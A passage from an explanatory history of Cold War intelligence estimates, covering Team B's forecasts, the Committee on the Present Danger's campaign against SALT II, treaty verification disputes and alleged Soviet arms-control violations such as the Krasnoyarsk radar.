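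According to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just cut the growth rate of military spending when Team B was writing, and they did not raise it again for nine years. The agencies missed this too. Until 1982, they estimated that spending had grown by 4 to 5 percent a year since 1976. CIA analysts then worked out that the average had been about 2 percent and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. Congress heard the new figures in 1983. Over seven years, annual growth of 4 to 5 percent adds 32 to 41 percent to a budget, while annual growth of 2 percent adds about 15 percent.

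The wider economy was slowing as well. The CIA's 1981 survey put growth at little more than 1 percent a year in 1979 and 1980, the worst two-year period since the Second World War.

The panel was right that Soviet leaders tolerated an extraordinary military burden. The CIA later estimated it at 15 to 17 percent of GNP. Garthoff thinks even this was almost certainly too low, though Soviet prices were so arbitrary that even the Soviet government did not know the true figure. He judges that the burden gave Soviet leaders strong reasons to want lower spending and affected both their military programs and their arms control policy, but did not force them to negotiate.

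### A peak of danger in the early 1980s

Team B used the breadth of the Soviet programs to estimate when the threat might peak. It reasoned that the buildup was a considerable economic and political burden and that the West might decide to reverse the trend before it was too late, so the threat might be "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". The panel also wrote that within ten years Moscow might well expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The argument from economic strain fits badly with the panel's own paper on the economy. If civilian needs placed no constraint on Soviet forces, as that paper held, economic strain gave Moscow little reason to hurry.

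The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did match the panel's expectations. The panel had cited Soviet behavior in the Middle East in 1973 and in Angola as signs of a growing willingness to take risks. In its 1981 survey, the CIA called the invasion the first direct involvement of Soviet ground forces outside the Soviet bloc.

However, the Soviet Union did not directly challenge the West militarily in the years after the report, and it held back from intervening militarily in Poland in late 1980 and again in late 1981. It also lacked the superiority that the panel foresaw. Garthoff counts 9,200 American strategic warheads against 6,000 Soviet ones in 1980, and 12,700 against 10,700 in 1990, when the gap was smallest. Warhead counts alone do not show who would win a war, but from 1981 Soviet intelligence was on alert for an American surprise attack, which is hard to reconcile with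 the idea that Soviet leaders felt confident. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament.

Others besides Team B expected Soviet strength to peak. The December 1980 estimate contained two rival sets of judgments, from the Director of Central Intelligence and from the heads of military intelligence, but both sides accepted that Soviet strength would peak in the early to middle 1980s. Garthoff doubts that it peaked then.

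### The agencies' own errors

In April 1989 CIA analysts compared the official forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with the forces the Soviet Union had built. Their review, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, is in the same collection as the 1981 survey, with Garthoff's comments. They found that forecasts of the total number of missile launchers and bombers were accurate throughout the 1970s, largely because forecasters knew from the SALT limits what to expect.

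The estimators did much worse at predicting how fast Moscow would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they forecast that it would replace over 90 percent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60 percent. They made the same kind of error in every estimate from 1974 to 1986, and even the projections that assumed the lowest Soviet effort were too high. In the 1985 estimate, they predicted that Moscow would replace almost its whole ICBM force within ten years. By the time of the review, more than a third of that period had passed and about 10 percent of the force was new.

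The agencies also often expected new weapons sooner than they arrived. Of 17 Soviet weapon systems since 1970, ten entered service later than the agencies had forecast, six when forecast, and one earlier. In an extreme case that Garthoff gives, the agencies forecast in 1972 that a heavy bomber would arrive in 1978, but it first appeared in 1988.

The 1989 reviewers offered three explanations for the early dates. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, some programs had run into expensive technical problems, and Moscow had slowed others to stay within arms control limits. The last explanation contradicts Team B, which had described the Soviet buildup as "not moderated" by SALT.

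From 1970 to 1977, the true number of Soviet warheads fell between the agencies' low and high forecasts, but by the middle of the decade this was because two mistakes canceled out. The agencies underestimated the number of warheads on each submarine missile by about half, and they expected new missiles to enter service much faster than the missiles did. According to Garthoff, even the lowest forecast was too high every year from 1978 to 1985.

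These overestimates began with the 1974 estimate, two years before Team B met, so Team B cannot have started them. The president's advisory board and Team B attacked the 1974 and 1975 estimates as too complacent. Those estimates may have underrated other things, but they already exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its forces.

The panel may still have made the later errors worse. Garthoff attributes some later forecasts' moves toward the panel's views on particular weapons to new evidence. But he also thinks the exercise contributed to a split over Soviet doctrine in the estimates of the late 1970s, and that the military services' support for the more pessimistic view helped keep forecasts of Soviet forces high.

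The agencies also found it hard to correct a mistake once they knew about it. By 1982 CIA analysts could see that the forecasts for individual weapons, though each was reasonable, added up to a force Moscow could have bought only with a massive and very unlikely increase in spending. But they could not tell which of the forecasts to cut. In 1986 the head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis proposed a footnote to explain the problem, but the estimate appeared without it.

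### What Soviet leaders wanted

On Soviet leaders' beliefs and aims, which counts of weapons cannot settle, the panel's record is more mixed, partly because the evidence is.

Official analysts came close to agreeing with Team B about military doctrine. The CIA's 1981 survey described a Soviet doctrine that called for forces able to fight and win future wars. An earlier official review, covering about a decade of estimates to the mid-1970s, admitted that in the 1960s the agencies had failed to convey how determined Moscow was to build such forces. It also described Soviet leaders as regarding arms control mainly as a way to hold back American weapons, which is much the same as what Team B said about SALT.

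The panel went further, claiming that Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war and that parity, nuclear stability and sufficiency played no "noticeable role" in Soviet military thinking. Garthoff calls the second claim demonstrably untrue. The panel itself had conceded that Khrushchev, and various spokesmen for several years after him, appeared to accept mutual deterrence. It attributed this to American superiority at the time and said the signs of acceptance had since disappeared.

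In June 1988 CIA analysts compared public debates among Soviet officers and politicians with secret sources. They concluded that the leadership had "come to believe" it could not win an all-out nuclear war in any meaningful sense, even by striking first. This finding describes Gorbachev's government, and the phrase "come to believe" leaves open whether Brezhnev's had thought otherwise. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever expected to survive and win such a war, though he accepts that nobody can fully settle the matter.

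The hardening of Soviet sites was as ambiguous as before. Team B had counted more than 700 command facilities built to withstand nuclear attack. The CIA's 1981 survey noted that harder missile silos and more submarine missiles allowed Soviet forces to absorb an American attack and still destroy most of the US population, as deterrence requires.

### Verdicts on the panel

Garthoff concludes that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the estimates proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. He thinks the United States needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976 that might have foreseen a weakening Soviet Union. He recommends Anne Cahn's 1998 history, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA*.

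His verdict fits the weapons forecasts but is too sweeping for the rest of the report. The panel had reason to complain about the missing discussion of the SS-20 and civil defense. The agencies had also misjudged Soviet spending, but they had already corrected the figures themselves, and the panel drew the wrong lesson from the correction.

The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, published in 2025, reprints excerpts from the report with a short introduction. It calls the official assessments of the 1970s "divorced from reality" and credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging, political pressure, rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each weapon separately, and thereby changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The institute believes American assessments of rivals still suffer from some of these faults.

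The institute's excerpts come from the report's introduction and summary. They include none of the ten papers on particular weapons, which contain most of the failed forecasts. They also omit the panel's statements that the organizers had chosen its members for their somber views, that it had attempted no net assessment and that it had too little time. Someone who read only the excerpts would have difficulty judging how far to trust the conclusions.

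The institute has a stronger argument about mirror-imaging, because that criticism does not depend on whether the forecasts came true, and the CIA's reviewers accepted part of it in 1977. The institute's claim that Team B changed the CIA's methods is harder to support, because the exercise did little to change the estimates. According to Garthoff, after Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff, he asked what the CIA had done with the report, but the new administration did not pursue the question.

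## How did the Committee on the Present Danger use such estimates against SALT II?

The Committee on the Present Danger (CPD) was a private group that campaigned for higher defense spending and against SALT II. It introduced itself to the press on 11 November 1976, nine days after Jimmy Carter's election, while Team B was still finishing its report. Nitze, one of Team B's advisers, helped found the group, and Pipes joined the following year. Edward Teller, who served on the advisory board that had pushed for the Team B exercise, was also a member.

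The founders' view of Soviet power predated Team B. Vaisse (2002), in *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records*, dates their first planning meeting to 12 March 1976, five months before Team B first met. Eugene Rostow, one of the founders, had chaired a task force of the Coalition for a Democratic Majority (1975) that was already calling for more defense spending in response to a "massive arms build-up" by Moscow. Team B gave this view more authority because its members had read the secret evidence. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze had made a similar claim to Carter's campaign, saying that he knew the classified facts and that anyone who saw them would agree with him.

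Rostow later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he and his allies had first tried to change the Democratic Party, failed, and decided that only a bipartisan group had a chance. Nelson (1976), reporting the launch for the Associated Press, listed former cabinet members from four administrations, including Dean Rusk, Secretary of State under Kennedy and Johnson, and John Connally, Nixon's Treasury Secretary. The group had raised about $75,000 from 40 contributors. In its first statement, it warned of a "Soviet drive for dominance" and called for more military spending. David Packard, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, suggested an increase of 2 to 4 percent after inflation, and Nitze wanted more. *To Be Free, Secure, and Influential*, a historian's conference paper, argues that the founders set the group up as a nonpartisan organization so that the press would treat them as disinterested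 experts.

Vaisse considers pamphlets perhaps the most important work of the Committee on the Present Danger. *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?* (1977) dealt with Soviet aims, and *Is America Becoming Number 2?* (1978) with the military balance. *Is SALT II a Fair Deal for the United States?* came out on 25 May 1979, about three weeks before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

### The fight over Paul Warnke

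In February 1977 Carter nominated Paul Warnke to direct the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and to lead the SALT delegation. Warnke thought the United States and the Soviet Union were building weapons they did not need, and had compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Warnke Nomination* (1977) records that an unsigned memorandum attacking him was already circulating when the hearings opened. Senator Frank Church, who was presiding, said the Coalition for a Democratic Majority had prepared it.

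Nitze wrote to the committee that Warnke had a "highly cavalier attitude" toward cuts in American forces and might not be a competent judge of military questions. He also objected to one man holding both posts. The letter did not mention verification. When Nitze testified, he appeared to agree with a senator's suggestion that he was a better American than Warnke, though he later blamed a misunderstanding.

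Senator John Danforth told his colleagues that in voting on Warnke's nomination as negotiator they were voting "for a philosophy even more than for an individual", because Warnke would return with a treaty. The Senate confirmed him by 58 votes to 40, which was enough for a nomination. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, which would have been 66 of those 98.

The CPD kept up the pressure while Warnke negotiated. Its leaders met Carter in August 1977. Nitze presented *Current SALT II Negotiating Posture* at a CPD press conference in 1978, fifteen months before the treaty was signed, and the group issued a new version of the paper in spring 1979.

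### Unequal limits

SALT II limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that limit, the Soviet Union could keep about 300 launchers for very large missiles, while the United States could have none. Lindsay (1979), in *Two Views on SALT*, interviewed Nitze and Warnke separately for *Newsweek* that May. Nitze said each of these missiles had seven times the power of the largest American missile with multiple warheads. He wanted the treaty to allow both sides the same number of these very large missiles, as close to zero as Moscow would accept.

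Nitze added that some Soviet warheads had 625 times the explosive yield of those on American Poseidon submarine missiles. He was comparing one of the largest Soviet warheads with one of the smallest American ones. He also said that accuracy and reliability worried him more than size.

Warnke replied that the Soviets had made most of the concessions and would make no more. Without the treaty, he said, they would increase their missile launchers and bombers from 2,550 to about 3,000, while the United States had slightly more than 2,000. By his count, the treaty would make the Soviets give up about 300 of their existing weapons. Nitze thought the arms programs would be about the same with or without the treaty, so he saw little value in these limits.

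### The threat to land-based missiles

Nitze's central argument was that a Soviet attack could destroy Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. He had made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, using projections by his former assistant T. K. Jones that gave Moscow an immense lead in throw-weight, the payload that missiles can lift. In the attack he imagined, Soviet warheads would destroy the American silos while killing relatively few civilians. The president might then give in rather than use submarines and bombers against Soviet cities, because their inhabitants would be in shelters or the countryside and Moscow would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.

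Nitze doubted that this would happen. He argued that Soviet leaders could foresee how such a war would end and would take bigger risks in places like Africa and the Middle East, expecting Washington to back down. The argument was hard to test because any Soviet intervention abroad could count as evidence that the missile balance had encouraged it.

The first step compared Soviet warheads with American silos. The treaty allowed the Soviets at most 300 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, or 3,000 warheads, which was three for each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. Cutting both sides' launchers could raise this ratio if the heavy missiles remained. With 800 American silos, the same force would have nearly four warheads for each. Nitze therefore wrote to Carter in March 1977 that lower ceilings would increase the danger unless they also reduced Soviet throw-weight.

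Having enough warheads does not guarantee that they will destroy the silos. A common measure of a warhead's power against a silo is

K = Y^(2/3) / C²,

where Y is the yield and C is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving the miss distance increases K as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Errors in estimating accuracy are correspondingly costly. If warheads really miss by a third more than analysts think, K is only 56% of the estimate. American analysts were in fact overestimating the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles, and did not lower their figures until the mid-1980s, long after the debate.

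Carter's advisers challenged other assumptions when Nitze presented his case to them in Plains, Georgia, in July 1976. Nitze cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's Secretaries of State and Defense the next year, answered that this was a worst case and depended on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

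Later CIA calculations suggest they were right. The Soviet Union had about 260 million people, so 4.5 percent is roughly 12 million. That is close to the 15 million immediate deaths the CIA estimated in 1980 for the best Soviet preparation, with shelters full and cities evacuated, though the two calculations may have assumed different attacks. The Soviet Union could not have evacuated its cities without alerting the United States.

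The administration also disputed the idea that only Soviet missiles were becoming more dangerous. *Reflections The SALT Process*, a 1979 *New Yorker* article, reported figures given to senators that showed the two sides about equal in their ability to destroy silos and similar targets. In these projections, the Soviets would keep a slight lead through 1990, and both sides' ability would roughly triple by then. Nitze expected the Soviets' ability to grow tenfold by the treaty's end in 1985.

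The administration did accept that Minuteman was becoming more vulnerable. Nitze proposed building many more silos than missiles and moving the missiles among them, so that Soviet planners would not know which silos to attack. He complained that the treaty's wording seemed to forbid this. But his proposal would also have complicated verification, because hidden missiles are harder for treaty monitors to count.

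### Soviet intentions

Nitze's scenario also depended on what Soviet leaders believed. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans wanted to keep nuclear war unthinkable, while Moscow was preparing to fight and survive one. Team B would make the same argument later that year. Nitze admitted in the article that the Soviet buildup was "ambiguous" and could be aimed at parity or superiority, but he assumed superiority in his recommendations.

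Warnke objected to making arms limits depend on Soviet conduct in general. He said the United States could not withdraw SALT as a punishment because the treaty served Americans' own security. Asked about Soviet actions in Africa, Nitze said Americans should expect Soviet leaders to do only what the treaty strictly required. He did not accuse Moscow of planning to break it.

On this view, even perfect monitoring would not have made the treaty acceptable, because Nitze would still have objected to the advantage Moscow gained from having 300 heavy missiles with ten warheads each. He told *Newsweek* that on-site inspection would not be very effective, because an inspector would need a screwdriver to count a missile's warheads, and crews could change the warheads six hours later. Warnke agreed that inspection would be of no use for SALT II.

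### The dispute over verification

The CPD argued that the treaty was unverifiable. Its defense analyst, Charles Kupperman, defended that position against Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists in a July 1979 newspaper debate (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979). The CPD emphasized verification less than unequal limits and missile vulnerability, but for a few months verification mattered more to undecided senators.

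The main reason was the Iranian revolution. Early in 1979 the United States lost two important CIA listening posts in Iran, as Time's *The fate of SALT II may depend on "verification"* reported. The posts intercepted telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to its own engineers during a test. American analysts could use these signals to estimate the missile's weight, its payload and the number of warheads it released. The Iranian sites were near enough to the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan to pick up signals soon after launch, when the curve of the Earth hides a missile from ground stations farther away.

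Verifying the treaty required such measurements because satellites could count silos but could not measure a missile's weight in flight. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and it treated a modified missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent.

The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, carried reports that Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, thought it would take five years to make up for the loss of the Iranian posts. That would have left less than two years of the treaty's term. However, the United States might have been able to monitor the treaty adequately before it replaced everything the posts had supplied, since ships, aircraft and other ground stations also collected signals.

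Soviet engineers could also encrypt the signals. They were already doing this with part of their telemetry, and the treaty let them continue except when it impeded verification, which left room for argument over which signals the United States needed. Moscow could claim that the encrypted data had no bearing on the treaty. American officials would have difficulty proving otherwise without exposing their methods, because naming the channels they could no longer read would reveal which ones they had been reading.

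Another monitoring problem was that a missile with one warhead may look the same from above as one with several. The negotiators dealt with this by adopting counting rules. Under SALT II, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads that could strike separate targets, every missile of that type counted as having them. A similar rule covered launchers. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like those for multiple-warhead missiles, and Moscow agreed to count all of them in the stricter, multiple-warhead category.

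The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile to the number tested, up to ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. *What SALT II Doesn't Do*, a 1979 critique, warned that Moscow might hide 30 or 40 warheads inside an SS-18, and noted that Turner would not promise that the United States could verify what Soviet missiles contained. The United States could not reliably observe the warheads inside a missile, but releasing 30 of them accurately would have required flight tests, which American sensors had a good chance of detecting. Without a treaty, Moscow could have tested and deployed such a missile openly.

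The treaty did not limit the Backfire bomber, whose range American agencies disagreed about. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental capability or increase its production rate, which he confirmed was no more than 30 a year. American intelligence could check production reasonably well but was less able to confirm in advance that crews would never refuel the bomber on the way to the United States. Critics also said the Backfire should have counted toward the Soviet ceiling. Better monitoring would not have resolved that objection, which was about unequal limits.

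Besides Brown's "double bind" argument, the administration asked senators to consider what monitoring would be like without the treaty. Warnke told *Newsweek* that without it, the Soviets would be free to hide their forces and interfere with American satellites and sensors. Each side would have to guess what the other was doing, he said, and "We'd both guess high".

### What the Senate committees found

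The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) contained evidence that both supporters and opponents of the treaty could use. It found that American intelligence could monitor most limits on numbers with high or fairly high confidence, most limits on the quality of weapons with high to moderate confidence, and a few provisions with low confidence. The committee explained that these ratings reflected the uncertainty of monitoring, not the military significance of an undetected violation.

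The committee also expected Moscow to exploit the treaty's ambiguities and to continue nearly all of its existing concealment. It cited two Soviet surprises under SALT I. The Soviets had fitted the much larger SS-19 missile into a slightly enlarged silo, and one of their submarine missiles had flown farther than American negotiators had assumed. But the committee found that complaints through the Standing Consultative Commission had stopped concealment from spreading, and it concluded that the treaty made Soviet forces easier to monitor. It also recommended regular competitive analysis of Soviet weapons by experts with a full range of views, a broader mix than Team B.

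The White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) said the Senate committee's findings confirmed that the treaty was adequately verifiable. Charles Mohr of the *New York Times*, in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (1979), cited Senate sources who said the committee drew no firm conclusion on that point. Mohr's account is closer to the text of the findings, in which the committee assessed what American intelligence could detect and left senators to decide whether it was enough.

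By then verification had become less of an obstacle. In July Senator Joseph Biden had called it the "cutting issue". *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, an article from later that summer, reported that Biden had studied the intelligence and decided the treaty was verifiable, as had Senator James Exon. John Glenn still wanted the monitoring questions settled before he would support the treaty.

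The Armed Services Committee was more hostile and concentrated on the military balance. *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (Kaiser, 1979) describes members pressing Brown about imbalances and omissions in July. In December the committee voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that found the treaty as it stood "not in the national security interests" of the United States. This report is the clearest known example of the CPD's influence on the Senate. Vaisse says drafts in the CPD's files show that the group was closely involved in writing the report. The CPD also tracked every senator's position and commissioned opinion polls.

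The Foreign Relations Committee had already voted 9 to 6 in November to send the treaty to the full Senate. Even in this friendlier committee, support was one vote short of two-thirds.

### Why the treaty stalled

The treaty's prospects had looked better in August, when Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, told senators that he could support SALT II only with a firm commitment to strengthen American forces. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* described the treaty's chances as improved. NZPA-Reuter's *Kissinger* reported that the debate was moving from the treaty's terms to American defense programs. The CPD had asked for higher defense spending since its first day, and now even some supporters of the treaty were making it a condition of their votes.

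At the end of August Church announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba, which delayed the treaty. It emerged that Soviet troops had been there since the 1960s and that American intelligence had lost track of them. In November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II. The full Senate never voted on it.

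*The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, a Christian Science Monitor article by an opponent of SALT II, claimed that the treaty lacked the votes even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nobody can check this, because undecided senators never had to vote. The committee votes make it plausible, and some liberals also disliked the treaty because it cut arsenals so little. But a Senate promise of more military spending might have won over enough doubters.

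The Senate's two-thirds rule probably did most to stop SALT II, because it let 34 senators defeat a treaty that a majority might have approved. The rule had been no obstacle in 1972, when the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. By 1979 the opposition was much larger, and the CPD had helped to organize it and supply its arguments. Soviet actions in Africa and the steady growth of Soviet forces would have worried senators even without the CPD. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended the treaty's remaining chance. Nitze considered the invasion proof that a weaker America had made Moscow bolder, but it did not show that a missile treaty had played any part.

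### SALT II under Reagan

Ronald Reagan had joined the CPD, though he took little part in its work. As president he appointed many of its members to his administration. Besides Rostow, Nitze and Pipes, they included William Casey as Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Allen as national security adviser, Jeane Kirkpatrick as ambassador to the United Nations and Richard Perle as an assistant secretary of defense.

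Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries largely kept to its numerical limits, although Moscow never made the cut to 2,250 that ratification would have required. In 1985, while accusing the Soviets of other violations, Reagan retired a missile submarine to stay within the limits. The United States deliberately exceeded them in November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired, by deploying one more cruise-missile bomber than they allowed. Reagan's decision to observe the treaty during its intended term disappointed the CPD. The decision fit Warnke's argument that Soviet forces would grow faster without limits better than it fit Nitze's view that the treaty made little difference.

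## Did the Soviet Union cheat on its arms agreements?

The Soviet Union broke at least two arms control treaties. It ran a very large biological weapons program after promising in 1972 to have none, and it built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. American officials accused it of much more, and some of those charges are still arguable. There is no good evidence for two of the most serious, which concerned toxin attacks in Southeast Asia and oversized nuclear tests.

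### Disputes settled in private

In the 1970s American officials raised their suspicions in the Standing Consultative Commission, whose two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, valued this privacy because it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. His testimony is in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), along with a State Department account of the questions each side had raised.

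The United States raised eight questions about Soviet compliance. In 1973 American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If the silos were meant for missiles, they would have broken the freeze on new launchers. Soviet officials said they were hardened launch-control posts. American intelligence kept watching and came to agree, and the United States closed the question in early 1977. Another dispute concerned the radar of an air defense system, the SA-5, which seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests. That could have been a first step toward an illegal missile defense, or a way of measuring the tests, which the treaty allowed. Moscow denied any violation, and the activity stopped soon after the Americans complained.

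The clearest breach was a missed deadline. The Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make room for new submarine missiles, but it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans brought it up. They promised to finish by 1 June and not to begin sea trials of any more replacement submarines until then, and they kept both promises.

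The commission could not fix a badly drafted rule. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. When the large SS-19 appeared, the State Department concluded that it did not violate the agreement. The two sides later wrote a definition into SALT II.

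The Soviets had complaints too. From 1973 the US Air Force covered some Minuteman silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet while crews worked on them, and Soviet officials called this deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather, but they cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate Soviet complaint.

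Some public accusations never reached the commission because American analysts had already explained them. In 1975, for example, there were reports that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, but the analysts traced the light to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

The State Department had reason to present a good record of Soviet compliance, since the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* described a similar official summary, from February 1978, as an attempt to calm critics. But the settlements included changes in behavior that the United States could check for itself. Critics also kept repeating charges after the two governments had dealt with them. An undated list of alleged violations in the CIA's files includes the launch-control silos, the SS-19 and the late dismantling.

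### The charge sheets of the 1980s

The Reagan administration made its accusations in public. At Congress's request, the president sent it a first report on Soviet compliance on 23 January 1984. The report covered seven subjects and graded its findings by how sure the administration was of them, according to the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984).

| Charge | Finding in January 1984 | Standing now |
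|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | violation | confirmed |
| Toxin attacks ("yellow rain") | violation | unsupported |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | almost certain violation | confirmed |
| Encrypted missile-test signals | violation | ambiguous |
| SS-25 missile | probable violation | ambiguous, but probably correct |
| SS-16 missile | probable violation | ambiguous |
| Tests above 150 kilotons | likely violation | unsupported |

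The other finding was that Moscow gave inadequate notice of a military exercise in 1981, which broke a political commitment, not a treaty. SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, two of the treaties in the report, had been signed but not ratified, so the administration accused Moscow of defeating their purpose or breaking a political promise.

The administration's grades were fairly sensible. It admitted that its evidence on the SS-25, the SS-16 and nuclear testing was ambiguous. Its worst error was to combine the biological program and the toxin attacks in a single finding, with equal confidence in both.

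Reagan already had a harsher study of Soviet conduct since 1958, which the General Advisory Committee, a panel attached to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had sent him in December 1983. Time's *A report on arms infractions* recounts that the White House held the study for ten months, then released a summary under pressure from conservative Republican senators. The committee found "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements it examined, meaning violations serious enough to give the other party grounds for suspending or ending a treaty. A count like this gives a missed deadline the same weight as a secret weapons program, so it is a poor measure of how much danger the breaches caused.

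The administration sent further reports in February and December 1985. It sometimes cleared Moscow of a charge. In a directive reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, for example, it judged that a missile submarine rebuilt to carry cruise missiles broke no commitment, though the submarine was about as threatening as before. By the time Reagan signed the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he was describing the four documents together as evidence of a "continuing pattern".

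The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) shows American officials preparing for its October session by working out a reply to a Soviet proposal on dismantling submarine launchers. But its privacy had made it easier for either side to correct a mistake without admitting it publicly, and after 1984 Moscow could seldom do that on the largest issues.

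### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Article VI of the ABM Treaty let each country build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). A large inland radar could help guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, a country that already had them could put up a nationwide missile defense much faster. The treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space.

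Soviet leaders approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). American satellites had photographed it by the summer of 1983. Analysts then realized it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The building stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

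Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking satellites. It would have done some tracking, but Podvig notes that it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that it faced a poor direction for tracking satellites but an ideal one for closing the last gap in Soviet warning coverage. Supporters of arms control did not accept this explanation either, and Paul Warnke told Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation.

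Americans disagreed about why Moscow had built the radar. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) claimed there were "unambiguous signs" that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense, said radars of this kind were the foundation of any territorial defense, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA officer, told a congressional committee that the radar could also supply tracking data to a missile defense. But an internal CIA report of June 1986, declassified only in 2000, concluded that the radar was meant to close the warning gap and that the Soviets had put it inland to save money and be near transport. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, judges this report accurate.

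Two former Soviet experts on arms control, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later gave much the same account in a book that Michael Krepon draws on in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Building at Noril'sk, a legal site in the far north, would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper site and used space tracking as the cover story.

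Soviet officials knew the story was weak. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee specialist, wrote in a note published by the National Security Archive that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In November 1987 five senior officials suggested using the radar to get concessions from Washington. In their memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, also published by the archive, they complained that the United States had put a new radar into service at Thule, in Greenland. The complaint had some basis in the treaty's text because Greenland is not on the edge of American territory, but Washington maintained that it was modernizing a station older than the treaty.

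A Soviet official was still denying a violation in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes him comparing the radar station's size to that of an Egyptian pyramid. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum.

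The Soviet military never finished the radar. Podvig adds that the gap it was supposed to close mattered little, because the only American missiles that could have used it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike. Moscow had therefore broken a central rule of the treaty for a small military gain. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that American negotiators told Moscow in 1988 that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood.

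### The biological weapons program and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological facility. Reports reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was possible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region. Soviet doctors repeated the account to American scientists in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, considered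 it plausible.

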